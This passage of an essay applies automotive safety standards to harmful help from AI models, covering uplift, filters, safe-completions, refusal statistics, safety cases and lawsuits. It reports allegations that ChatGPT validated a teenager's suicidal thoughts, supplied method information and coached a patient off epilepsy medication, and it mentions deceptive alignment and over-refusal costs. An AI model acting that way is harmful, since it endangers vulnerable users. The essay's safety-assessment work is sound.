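Let *n* be the number of people who try to injure someone by a certain method. Let *p*₁ be the share who succeed with the model's answer and *p*₀ the share who would have succeeded without it. The number of injuries the model adds is then

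*n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Suppose 1,000 people try in a year and 6% succeed with the model's answer, resulting in 60 injuries. The table compares three baselines, again with invented figures.

| What people have without the model | Success rate without it | Injuries without it | Injuries the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge only | 1% | 10 | 50 |
| An internet search engine | 5% | 50 | 10 |
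| An equally good model from another company | 6% | 60 | 0 |

The answer is the same in every row, but it adds 50 injuries, 10 or none, depending on the baseline. A developer that wants to report a small uplift can choose a baseline in which people already have a lot of help.

The last row is particularly misleading. Suppose only two companies offer such a model, and people without either would use a search engine. Each company can truthfully claim zero uplift over its rival, because users it refused would go there instead. Yet if both refused, injuries would fall from 60 to 50. An assessor should therefore also calculate uplift against a baseline with no comparable model.

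The formula also assumes that the number of people who try stays the same. If a model makes a difficult method look easy, more people may attempt it, and injuries can rise even if the success rate does not.

ISO 21448 introduces the baseline later in the analysis. When a car brakes for a road sign and another car hits it, the collision counts in full, whether or not a human driver might also have crashed on that journey. The developer compares the car with human drivers when setting an acceptance criterion from accident statistics. An assessor of hazardous help can follow the same order, first recording all 60 injuries as harm to which the model contributed, then using the baseline to judge whether the risk is unreasonable.

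### A laboratory trial with novices

Real estimates of uplift require experiments with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence.

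The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. The models ran without safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, although 68.8% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without.

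After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could plausibly be anything from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. Participants with models also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped.

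The trial is good evidence that these models did not give these novices a very large uplift compared with using the internet, but much weaker evidence that there was no uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

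The researchers' records also show how a limitation can reduce a hazard. In one task, the models frequently gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These errors made the models less useful to honest researchers, but they would also hinder someone trying to produce a dangerous virus, and a more accurate model would remove that obstacle.

For that reason, the result cannot be applied to later models. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make significantly fewer of these errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Users may also get better at getting help from models. In the trial, participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

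The trial also differed from a real attempt to make a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials, and completed separate tasks rather than one continuous project. They were all novices, so the result does not show what a model adds for someone with training. The comparison group had no language models, so the trial measured uplift over the internet rather than over a competitor's model.

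### Thresholds that treat capability as a warning

Some developers respond to this problem by setting capability thresholds and committing to stronger safeguards if a model reaches one. A threshold might be the ability to give a novice meaningful help with a biological or chemical weapon. Developers commonly report the relevant tests in the system cards they publish with new models. This reverses the logic of a performance insufficiency, because the developer takes extra precautions when a model does well on a test.

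Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In ISO's terms, this resembles a potential functional insufficiency, where nobody has yet established the link to hazardous behaviour.

The precaution is compatible with Hong and colleagues' results. Because risk also depends on severity, even a small increase in the probability of a biological attack could be an unreasonable risk. The severity scale in ISO 26262 is not designed for such cases. Its highest class already includes a crash that kills one person, so an attack that killed thousands would receive the same rating.

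A capability threshold determines when a developer must do more, but not how much risk may remain afterwards, so it is also not an acceptance criterion. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls risk-management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". An assessor who learns that a model is below a threshold still has to judge the risk from the help it can give.

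### Whether harm includes mental harm

All four cases involve bodily injury, but many complaints about chatbots do not. In California lawsuits against OpenAI, plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, partly by reinforcing delusional beliefs, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Whether such harm belongs in the hazard analysis depends on the definition of "harm".

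ISO's definition of harm includes damage to people's health. Gallina observes in *Safety of the Intended Functionality* that this does not exclude mental harm, but that engineers have so far considered only physical harm. For example, they estimate severity with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades bodily injuries.

Gallina proposes that engineers include mental harm when they estimate severity and controllability. An anxious driver may find it harder to take back control of an automated car, and automation might worsen some drivers' existing conditions. Including mental harm would also affect comparisons between old and new systems. Some developers follow a principle known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, which accepts a new system if it is at least as good overall as the one it replaces. If they count only bodily injuries, a system could pass this test while making people's mental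 health worse.

Gallina's proposal is short, and he leaves collecting evidence on such conditions to future work. But the argument applies more strongly to a chatbot than to a car, because a conversation can directly affect a person's mental state. If the assessor accepts the proposal, a model that encourages a user's delusions may contribute to harm even if nobody is physically injured.

The assessor would then need to distinguish damage to health from ordinary distress. Otherwise, a correct explanation of a serious diagnosis could count as harmful just because it upset the patient. The European Union's product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, offers a workable limit because it covers damage to psychological health only if medically recognised.

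### Defects in products built as designed

Product liability law has long dealt with products that injure people even though nothing went wrong in the factory. American law distinguishes between manufacturing defects and design defects. If one saw leaves the factory with a cracked guard, it has a manufacturing defect. If the drawings specify a guard that is too short, every saw built to them has a design defect.

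A manufacturing defect resembles a malfunction in ISO 26262, because the product departs from its intended design. A design defect resembles an insufficiency of specification on the contribution reading. A manufacturer cannot defeat a design-defect claim merely by showing that it built the product as designed. American law also recognises failure to warn, which is perhaps the closest legal equivalent of the missing reminder in Case 2.

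Judging a design requires a standard from outside it. California courts may consider whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test is similar to weighing costs under ALARP.

The EU directive uses one general test for all defects. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

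The directive may still be hard to apply to accurate help. Under its recitals, information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book, for example. In Case 2, the injured colleague could argue that the AI system was defective because it produced explanations without necessary warnings. The developer could answer that the complaint is about information. The directive's text does not clearly settle which of them is right.

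### *Raine v. OpenAI* and related lawsuits

American courts are considering similar arguments. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. According to a summary by the law firm Anderson Kill, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods. The parents claim negligence and strict liability. They describe the lack of effective safeguards as a design defect, a theory that does not require the information to have been wrong. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) adds that they rely on what an ordinary customer would expect of a safe product.

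OpenAI denies the allegations. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, citing NBC News, quotes the company's answer that any harm was due at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". ISO 21448 would treat some of these differently, because its scope includes reasonably foreseeable unintended use. Adam's parents argue that the outcome was foreseeable.

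The San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

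By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects.

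Another lawsuit comes closer to alleging an insufficiency of specification. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine, and that she died as a result. Their lawyers criticise OpenAI's Model Spec itself. It treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a rule that users cannot override, but gives lower authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice.

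The alleged advice was dangerous for the patient, so the facts resemble Case 1 more than Case 2. But the parents' objection to the rule would apply even if the model had followed the rule perfectly. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. The company had not yet answered the claim in court when IBTimes UK reported on it.

Lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025 raise the problem of a user who intends to harm others. One complaint, quoted by Hindustan Times, alleges that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or "was never properly designed to recognize the threat". The first allegation resembles a performance insufficiency and the second an insufficiency of specification.

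OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the Florida cases. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports the company's argument that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. The argument is strongest in situations like Case 3, where the answer is accurate and the criminal purpose is hidden. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims.

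A recent decision about social media may help some of these plaintiffs. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that a California judge let a verdict against Meta and YouTube stand in June 2026. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of content. Meta expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

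The distinction between design and content helps plaintiffs who complain of missing safeguards or of features that keep users talking. It helps less when the answer itself contributes to the injury. The colleague in Case 2, for instance, could hardly explain how he was hurt without referring to what the model wrote about the guard.

The hazard analysis can go ahead before these rulings. If the courts decide that ChatGPT is a service, that will change who can recover damages and on what grounds, but not how likely someone is to lose a finger after following an explanation that omits the reminder.

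## Treating the harm as a failure of refusals, filters and access limits

When a model answers a dangerous question well, the assessor has no obvious limitation to record in the model. But if the developer installed a filter to stop such questions and it let this one through, the filter has a limitation. The most practical way to apply ISO 21448's concept of functional insufficiency to dangerous answers is therefore to treat each safeguard as a separate function with its own specification.

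Cars already work this way: the camera that should notice a sleeping driver can have an insufficiency even when the steering is faultless.

### Writing a specification for the safeguard

Suppose a developer's model can answer questions about poisons. The developer adds a filter and specifies that it must block requests for help with poisoning someone but allow questions about treatment, workplace safety and study. With this specification, an assessor can classify most of what goes wrong.

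| Event | Entry in the hazard analysis |
|---|---|
| The filter's software crashes and requests reach the model unchecked | Malfunctioning behaviour |
| The filter mistakes a listed kind of request for a harmless one | Performance insufficiency of the filter |
| The filter lets through a dangerous kind of request that nobody listed | Insufficiency of the filter's specification |
| The filter blocks a harmless request | An insufficiency only if the refusal contributes to harm |

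Case 4, in which the user states that he wants to injure someone, becomes a performance insufficiency if the specification covers stated violent purposes. The causal chain is complete, with the request as the triggering condition, the filter's wrong output as the output insufficiency, and the help that follows as the hazardous behaviour. The classification also leads engineers to the right remedy, because a filter that recognises more poisoning requests makes the product safer.

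The method also works for access limits. When a developer's check approves an unqualified applicant, the fault is a performance insufficiency if the rules required qualifications, and an insufficiency of specification if they did not. Trained refusal is harder to separate because it is part of the model's behaviour, but a developer can still specify and test it on its own.

Safeguards can be separate from the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two products have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the public with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. An assessor who examined only the weights would have to give both products the same hazard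 analysis.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. A model receives 10 million requests a day in a sensitive field, and 1 in 100,000 has a harmful purpose. A filter stops 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 0.5% of the rest.

There are then 100 harmful requests a day, of which the filter stops 99 and lets 1 through. It also refuses about 50,000 legitimate requests, or roughly 500 for every harmful one it stops. These figures belong in the hazard analysis as separate entries.

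| Figure | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests a day | How often the triggering condition occurs |
| 1% missed | The probability of hazardous behaviour once the condition is present |
| 1 harmful request answered a day | The rate to compare with the acceptance criterion |
| 50,000 legitimate requests refused a day | The cost of the safeguard, and a possible source of harm |

If 1 answer in 1,000 leads to an injury, the one request a day that the filter misses causes about one injury every three years. Without the filter, there would be about 36 injuries a year.

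Refusals can also contribute to injuries. If a child has swallowed a cleaning product and a parent asks which chemicals are poisonous, a refusal could delay treatment. Similarly, Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack.

In the example, the filter refuses about 18 million legitimate requests a year. If just 1 refusal in 10 million leads to an injury, refusals cause nearly 2 injuries a year, five times as many as missed requests cause. A stricter filter might miss 0.5% of harmful requests instead of 1%, but wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate requests instead of 0.5%. Injuries from missed requests would then fall by about 0.2 a year, while injuries from refusals would rise by nearly 2. The stricter filter is worse on these assumptions, although it could easily be better in a field where one missed request might kill thousands.

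The assessor also has to decide what to count as a demand. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that "rarely" might mean no more than one harmful behaviour in a million demands. If every request is a demand, the filter misses 1 in 10 million and passes easily. If only harmful requests are demands, it misses 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the limit. It makes more sense to count only harmful requests, since harmless ones don't test whether the filter can stop anything.

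Developers often use more than one filter, and the results depend heavily on how they connect the filters. Suppose a second filter has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests answered | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1 a day | 50,000 a day |
| Two filters, either of which can block | 1 every 100 days | About 100,000 a day |
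| Two filters that must agree to block | 2 a day | 250 a day |

The cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 resemble the last row. A first program screens all traffic, and a separate model then examines whatever the first program flags. This blocks fewer legitimate requests, but the second model cannot catch anything the first program missed. The figure of one harmful request every 100 days is optimistic in any case, because filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same requests.

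### When harmful and harmless requests are identical

The example depends on harmful requests looking different from harmless ones, but in Case 3 the man asks exactly what an honest student would ask.

Suppose 20 of the 100 harmful requests each day are word for word the same as students' questions. A filter that receives only the text has to treat identical texts alike, so if it lets the students' questions through, it can stop at most 80% of the harmful requests. To stop 99%, it would have to refuse the students' questions too.

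Neither outcome is a performance insufficiency, because no filter could do better with the same information. The developer has to choose between them in the specification. An access limit can help by adding information that the text lacks, such as whether the user works in a laboratory. Otherwise, the developer can change what the answer contains.

### From refusing requests to limiting answers

OpenAI trained its earlier models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, largely according to the user's apparent intention. In 2025, it adopted a method for GPT-5 based on the safety of the answer instead, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025).

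During training, each answer receives a score for safety, *s*, and a score for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal may be safe but gets little reward because it hardly helps. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details can score well on both safety and helpfulness, so training favours it.

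OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test used to be whether the user wanted instructions, but now it is whether the answer would amount to "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. If a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

This is an improvement for Case 3. The student and the man with a hidden purpose both receive the general explanation, so the safeguard does not depend on telling them apart. The assessor can compare the answer with a specified limit on detail, and an answer that exceeds it is a performance insufficiency.

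Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the answers from the version with the new training as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They also found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. The new version did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe.

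They also compared GPT-5 with an older model, o3, on 620 requests related to biological risks. Among the answers that violated the policy, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, but the result suggests that the method can make failures less severe as well as less frequent. By contrast, when a filter that can only allow or block lets a harmful answer through, the user gets all of it.

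The safeguard also gives honest users less detailed answers. Because a partial answer does not count as a refusal, the rate of wrongful refusals can fall while some researchers still do not get what they need. An assessor who wants to know how the safeguard affects honest users therefore has to measure how useful the answers are, too.

### Published rates of harmful answers and wrongful refusals

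Anthropic tests its models on clearly harmful requests and on harmless requests about equally sensitive subjects. Both sets cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The table presents the September 2026 results as the two kinds of error. "Model alone" means access through the programming interface without added instructions. Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, gives the model standing instructions that include safety rules.

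| Model | Harmful answers, model alone | Harmful answers, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The standing instructions reduced Fable 5.1's harmful answers by a factor of eleven without changing its weights. They also made all four models refuse more harmless requests.

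Some of the 5.33% may not be hazardous help. Much of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the request but then add related practical detail. Anthropic says it grades conservatively and that many of these answers discouraged drug use.

The figures for 2025 are similar. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests and Claude Opus 4 to 97.27%, which leaves 1.24% and 2.73% with harmful responses. Anthropic updates its tests regularly, so the difference between these figures and those for 2026 is not reliable evidence of a trend.

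Some new models reduce one error but increase the other, while others reportedly reduce both. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of deliberately difficult cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

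An assessor cannot copy these percentages directly into a hazard analysis, because developers choose the test requests and the mix may be very different from what real users send. Anthropic's figures also exclude the real-time filters used in its products, so they cover only some of the safeguards. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

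Refusing is also not always safe. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's view that a model has failed if it merely declines to talk to a user in crisis. The safeguard's specification should therefore state what the model must do instead of answering, such as directing the user to human help.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that accounts for both kinds of error. It scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and gives more weight to refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would score highest. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement, so it is more useful for Case 4 than for Case 2.

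Some safeguards only detect hazardous help after the model has given it. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. On Fable 5, the system identified 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It blocks nothing by itself. In a hazard analysis, it can count as reducing later harm, for example if Anthropic closes an account, but not as reducing the rate at which the model answers harmful requests.

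### Two arguments that a model is safe enough

Once a developer has specified and measured its safeguards, it still has to argue that they are adequate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to misuse, which it defines as a user intentionally getting an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. This is close to what ISO's definition excludes. The paper describes two kinds of safety case, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

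The inability argument is that the model cannot give the dangerous help. The developer identifies the capabilities an attacker would need, sets a threshold for each and tests whether the model reaches it. If the model does not, the developer needs no safeguard against that misuse. The argument no longer holds once a new version gains the capability.

The other argument, for models that do have the capability, is that the safeguards reduce the risk to an adequate level. The evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Since a real attacker may put in more effort than the testers, Shah and colleagues recommend giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They also recommend keeping the testers separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots.

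The same model may need both a safeguards argument and an inability argument. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so Anthropic has to rely on safeguards for those weapons. Its argument for new weapons is one of inability, because it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop them.

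Shah and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument from safeguards. Red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but they say more research is needed to relate this to overall risk. In the illustrative calculation, testers could estimate the 99%, but they could not find out how many users have a harmful purpose or how many answers lead to an injury, and the injury rate depends on both.

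Bloomfield and Rushby are more sceptical of the AI itself. They distinguish two approaches to assurance. The "trustworthiness" approach is to try to show, through careful training and testing, that the AI component behaves well. They prefer the "dependability" approach, which is to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that guard it. They argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, and that nobody understands how these models work internally well enough to provide the remaining confidence.

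This supports treating the safeguard as a separate function, but it also reveals a weakness in language filters. A guard on a boiler can measure pressure with a simple device, whereas a guard on a language model has to interpret language, so it is usually another AI model with the same problems. For guards that need AI to perceive the world, Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding further guards around them until the outermost ones are conventional systems that engineers can fully analyse. An access limit comes closest to such a system because checking an account against a list of approved customers requires no interpretation, although approving the customers still takes human judgement.

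### Hazards that the safeguard's specification misses

The approach works only after someone has identified the hazard by other means. Nobody would put saw guards on a list of dangerous subjects without first noticing that people forget to refit them. The filter in Case 2 would work as specified and let the question through. The assessor could call this an insufficiency of the filter's specification only after the injury, or after an analysis that predicted it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that a guard depends on well-defined safety requirements, because without them it cannot recognise an error. They therefore call for new hazard analysis methods suited to AI.

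The approach also doesn't cover a model that its developer releases without safeguards. Suppose two companies each have the traffic from the illustrative calculation. The first uses the filter, and its model answers one harmful request a day, which the company records as a performance insufficiency. The second company's model has no filter and answers 100 a day, but the company records nothing because it has no safeguard that could fall short. The more dangerous product would therefore have fewer recorded insufficiencies, as it would when a developer shortens its policy.

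Models with open weights raise a similar problem. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computer, without the filters and account checks that a developer runs on its servers. Artificial Analysis therefore tests open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated person could do. Trained refusals come with the weights, but the user can alter them. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model can add and specify its own filter. The approach then works for that product, but not for every other copy of the model.

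A more basic objection is that the approach classifies the filter as insufficient but leaves the model's help unclassified. The filter only outputs "allow" or "block", and a wrong output injures nobody if the model cannot give dangerous help. The filter's limitation is an insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, which here is the model's help. An assessor who records the filter's miss as an insufficiency has therefore already decided that the help was hazardous. Recording only the filter's insufficiency also narrows the search for remedies, since engineers may keep improving the filter without asking whether the model should give such detailed answers.

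### Protective functions and inherent hazards

Safety engineers have a good reply to the objection that the help remains unclassified. Many useful things are dangerous because they do their job. A saw blade has to be sharp, so engineers don't record its sharpness as an insufficiency. They record the blade as a hazard, fit a guard and analyse how the guard can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby give older examples, such as escape routes in mines and signalling that keeps two trains off the same track. Mining is inherently dangerous, and engineers made it safer without deciding that the mine had failed to meet its specification.

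On this view, an assessor does not have to find a defect in an accurate answer. The model's ability to help a poisoner is the hazard, and the filter is the protective function. This fits the general definition of hazard better than the narrower one in ISO 21448, because an unused capability is not yet behaviour.

Engineers also usually try to remove a hazard before they guard against it. For language models, this would mean deleting the dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues say that such "unlearning" has so far been technically elusive and may damage too many beneficial uses. Relying on protective functions is therefore more reasonable, although this doesn't make the filters any more accurate.

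The comparison with machinery also suggests how to treat a missing safeguard. A saw that needs a guard and comes without one is unsafe, even though no guard has failed. The assessor can likewise set a requirement for the whole product, such as "Do not give detailed help with poisoning to unapproved users". If the product's specification includes no safeguard that could meet this requirement, an assessor who accepts the contribution reading can record an insufficiency of specification at the product level. The developer of an open-weight model has to make this assessment before release, because it cannot add a filter to copies that other people already have.

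## Other categories under which the harm can be recorded

An assessor may conclude that neither "malfunction" nor "functional insufficiency" fits some of these harms. Case 2 involves no insufficiency on the shortfall reading, because the model correctly explained how to remove a saw guard. ISO 21448 may exclude Case 3, where the user hid his violent purpose, and probably excludes Case 4, where the user stated it. The injuries still need an entry in the hazard analysis. Other fields have several categories for them, each requiring different evidence.

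### Sorting by cause

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, which ISO excludes from its own definition of misuse. Malfunctions occur when a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from the widespread use of AI.

Cases 3 and 4 are both misuse under this scheme, whether or not the user hid his purpose. The assessor needs evidence of the user's intent, and the conversation in Case 3 contains none.

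Case 2 does not clearly fit any of these categories. The user meant no harm, one injured hand is not a systemic risk, and the model neither failed nor did anything unexpected. Bengio and colleagues count poor reliability as a malfunction and define reliability as how far a system functions as intended "by the developer or user". The explanation of the saw guard did what both the developer and the user intended. If the developer in Case 4 had specified a refusal, the definition would not settle whether the model was reliable, because the model functioned as the user intended but not as the developer did.

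The same difficulty arises with some of the harms that Bengio and colleagues describe. AI companions simulate personal relationships. Developers optimise some of them to keep users engaged, and these can foster psychological dependence. Such a companion does what its developer optimised it to do, and the harm can occur without anyone intending to hurt the user. Their report covers this dependence partly under malicious use and partly under systemic risks. This is not a mistake, since the report states that its categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, but an assessor who has to choose one entry gets little help from it.

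*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, has a category that fits Case 2. It describes malfunction risks as those where people without malicious intent use models "as intended, yet unintentionally cause harm", as the saw user does. This reverses the meaning of "malfunction" in ISO 26262, where the word requires a failure or a departure from the design intent.

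The definition was probably not written with accurate help in mind. It comes from a summary of the first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, and the summary's examples are false content, bias against certain groups, and models that operate harmfully outside a person's direct control. An assessor who uses this definition to record Case 2 as a malfunction should put it next to the entry, or engineers will look for a fault that does not exist.

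Bommasani and colleagues also recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. For Case 2, the assessor would compare the model's explanation with the ones people find in a manual or online, and the result would depend on that baseline, as it does with measured uplift.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use four areas, which they group by the kind of remedy each needs:

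- misuse, where a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm against the developer's intent;
- misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent;
- mistakes, where the system's outputs directly cause harm that it did not know would follow;
- structural risks, where harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems and no single one is at fault.

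The category for Case 2 depends on what the model knew. If it had not learned that people forget to refit guards, the missing reminder resembles a mistake. If it had learned this, the omission could count as misalignment, because Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. Testing what a model knew is difficult. Whether the explanation caused the injury "directly" is also debatable, since the user's forgetfulness came in between.

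| Scheme | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No clear category | Misuse | Misuse |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Malfunction | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistake or misalignment, depending on what the model knew | Misuse | Misuse, unless the developer intended such help |

Shah and colleagues are concerned with harm severe enough to affect all of humanity, so they would not analyse a workshop injury. They leave mistakes out of their paper because they expect standard engineering practices such as testing to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. But their remedies for mistakes make sense for Case 2. One is to improve the model's capabilities, and a more capable model might have added the reminder.

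All three schemes put Cases 3 and 4 in the same category, although a rule about stated violent purposes would have stopped the help in Case 4 but made no difference in Case 3. An assessor who writes only "misuse" records who was to blame but not what the developer could change.

### Defining a hazard without its cause

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, whatever the cause. ISO 14971, the medical device standard, uses the same definition, according to Koopman and Widen. Under this definition, the assessor can record a hazard in all three cases without first deciding whether anything malfunctioned or fell short. The hazard is the unguarded saw in Case 2 and the model's ability to give dangerous help in Cases 3 and 4.

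The broad definition of a hazard does not depend on the user's intention, but definitions of related terms can. Koopman and Widen quote an American military standard, MIL-STD-882E, which defines a mishap as an event that results in *unintentional* death, injury or damage. Under that definition, the deliberate injuries in Cases 3 and 4 would not be mishaps, even though their source could be a hazard. An assessor who adopts the broad definition of a hazard should therefore check whether the definitions of other terms depend on intention.

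Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the approach of Guide 51 for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They define a hazardous event as one that can cause harm, and their main example is a model's capability related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They enter it in a safety case whose argument has four levels:

1. The top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
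2. The argument divides this goal by hazardous event. One is the weapons-related capability. The other is deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developer's aims but pursues different ones.
3. For each event, the developer argues that it has controls in place during development, at deployment and after deployment.
4. Evidence, such as data or test results, supports each of these lower goals.

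A shorter example in the paper follows one hazard through the process. The weapons-related capability comes partly from the model's training data, which is too large for the developer to remove everything relevant. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model away from harmful answers. Because this works imperfectly, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The "risk owner", the person or body responsible for the decision, then accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it. The owner may also have to accept side effects of the remedy, such as a model that flatters its users more.

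This would cover Case 3 or Case 4 if the user wanted one of these kinds of weapon. It requires evidence about the model's whole life, including what the developer did before anyone could query it. It would not cover Case 2, because a cut hand is not a catastrophe. The structure would still work if the top goal were "the system does not create an unreasonable risk of injury". The developer would then also have to explain its training choices, such as whether reviewers rewarded short answers that left out precautions.

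Feakins and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the terms. By their own definitions, a capability would be a hazard rather than an event, and the hazardous event would be the model giving the help. The difference matters when the assessor estimates probability, because a model always has the capability but only sometimes gives the dangerous help.

### What Feakins and colleagues criticise in existing safety cases

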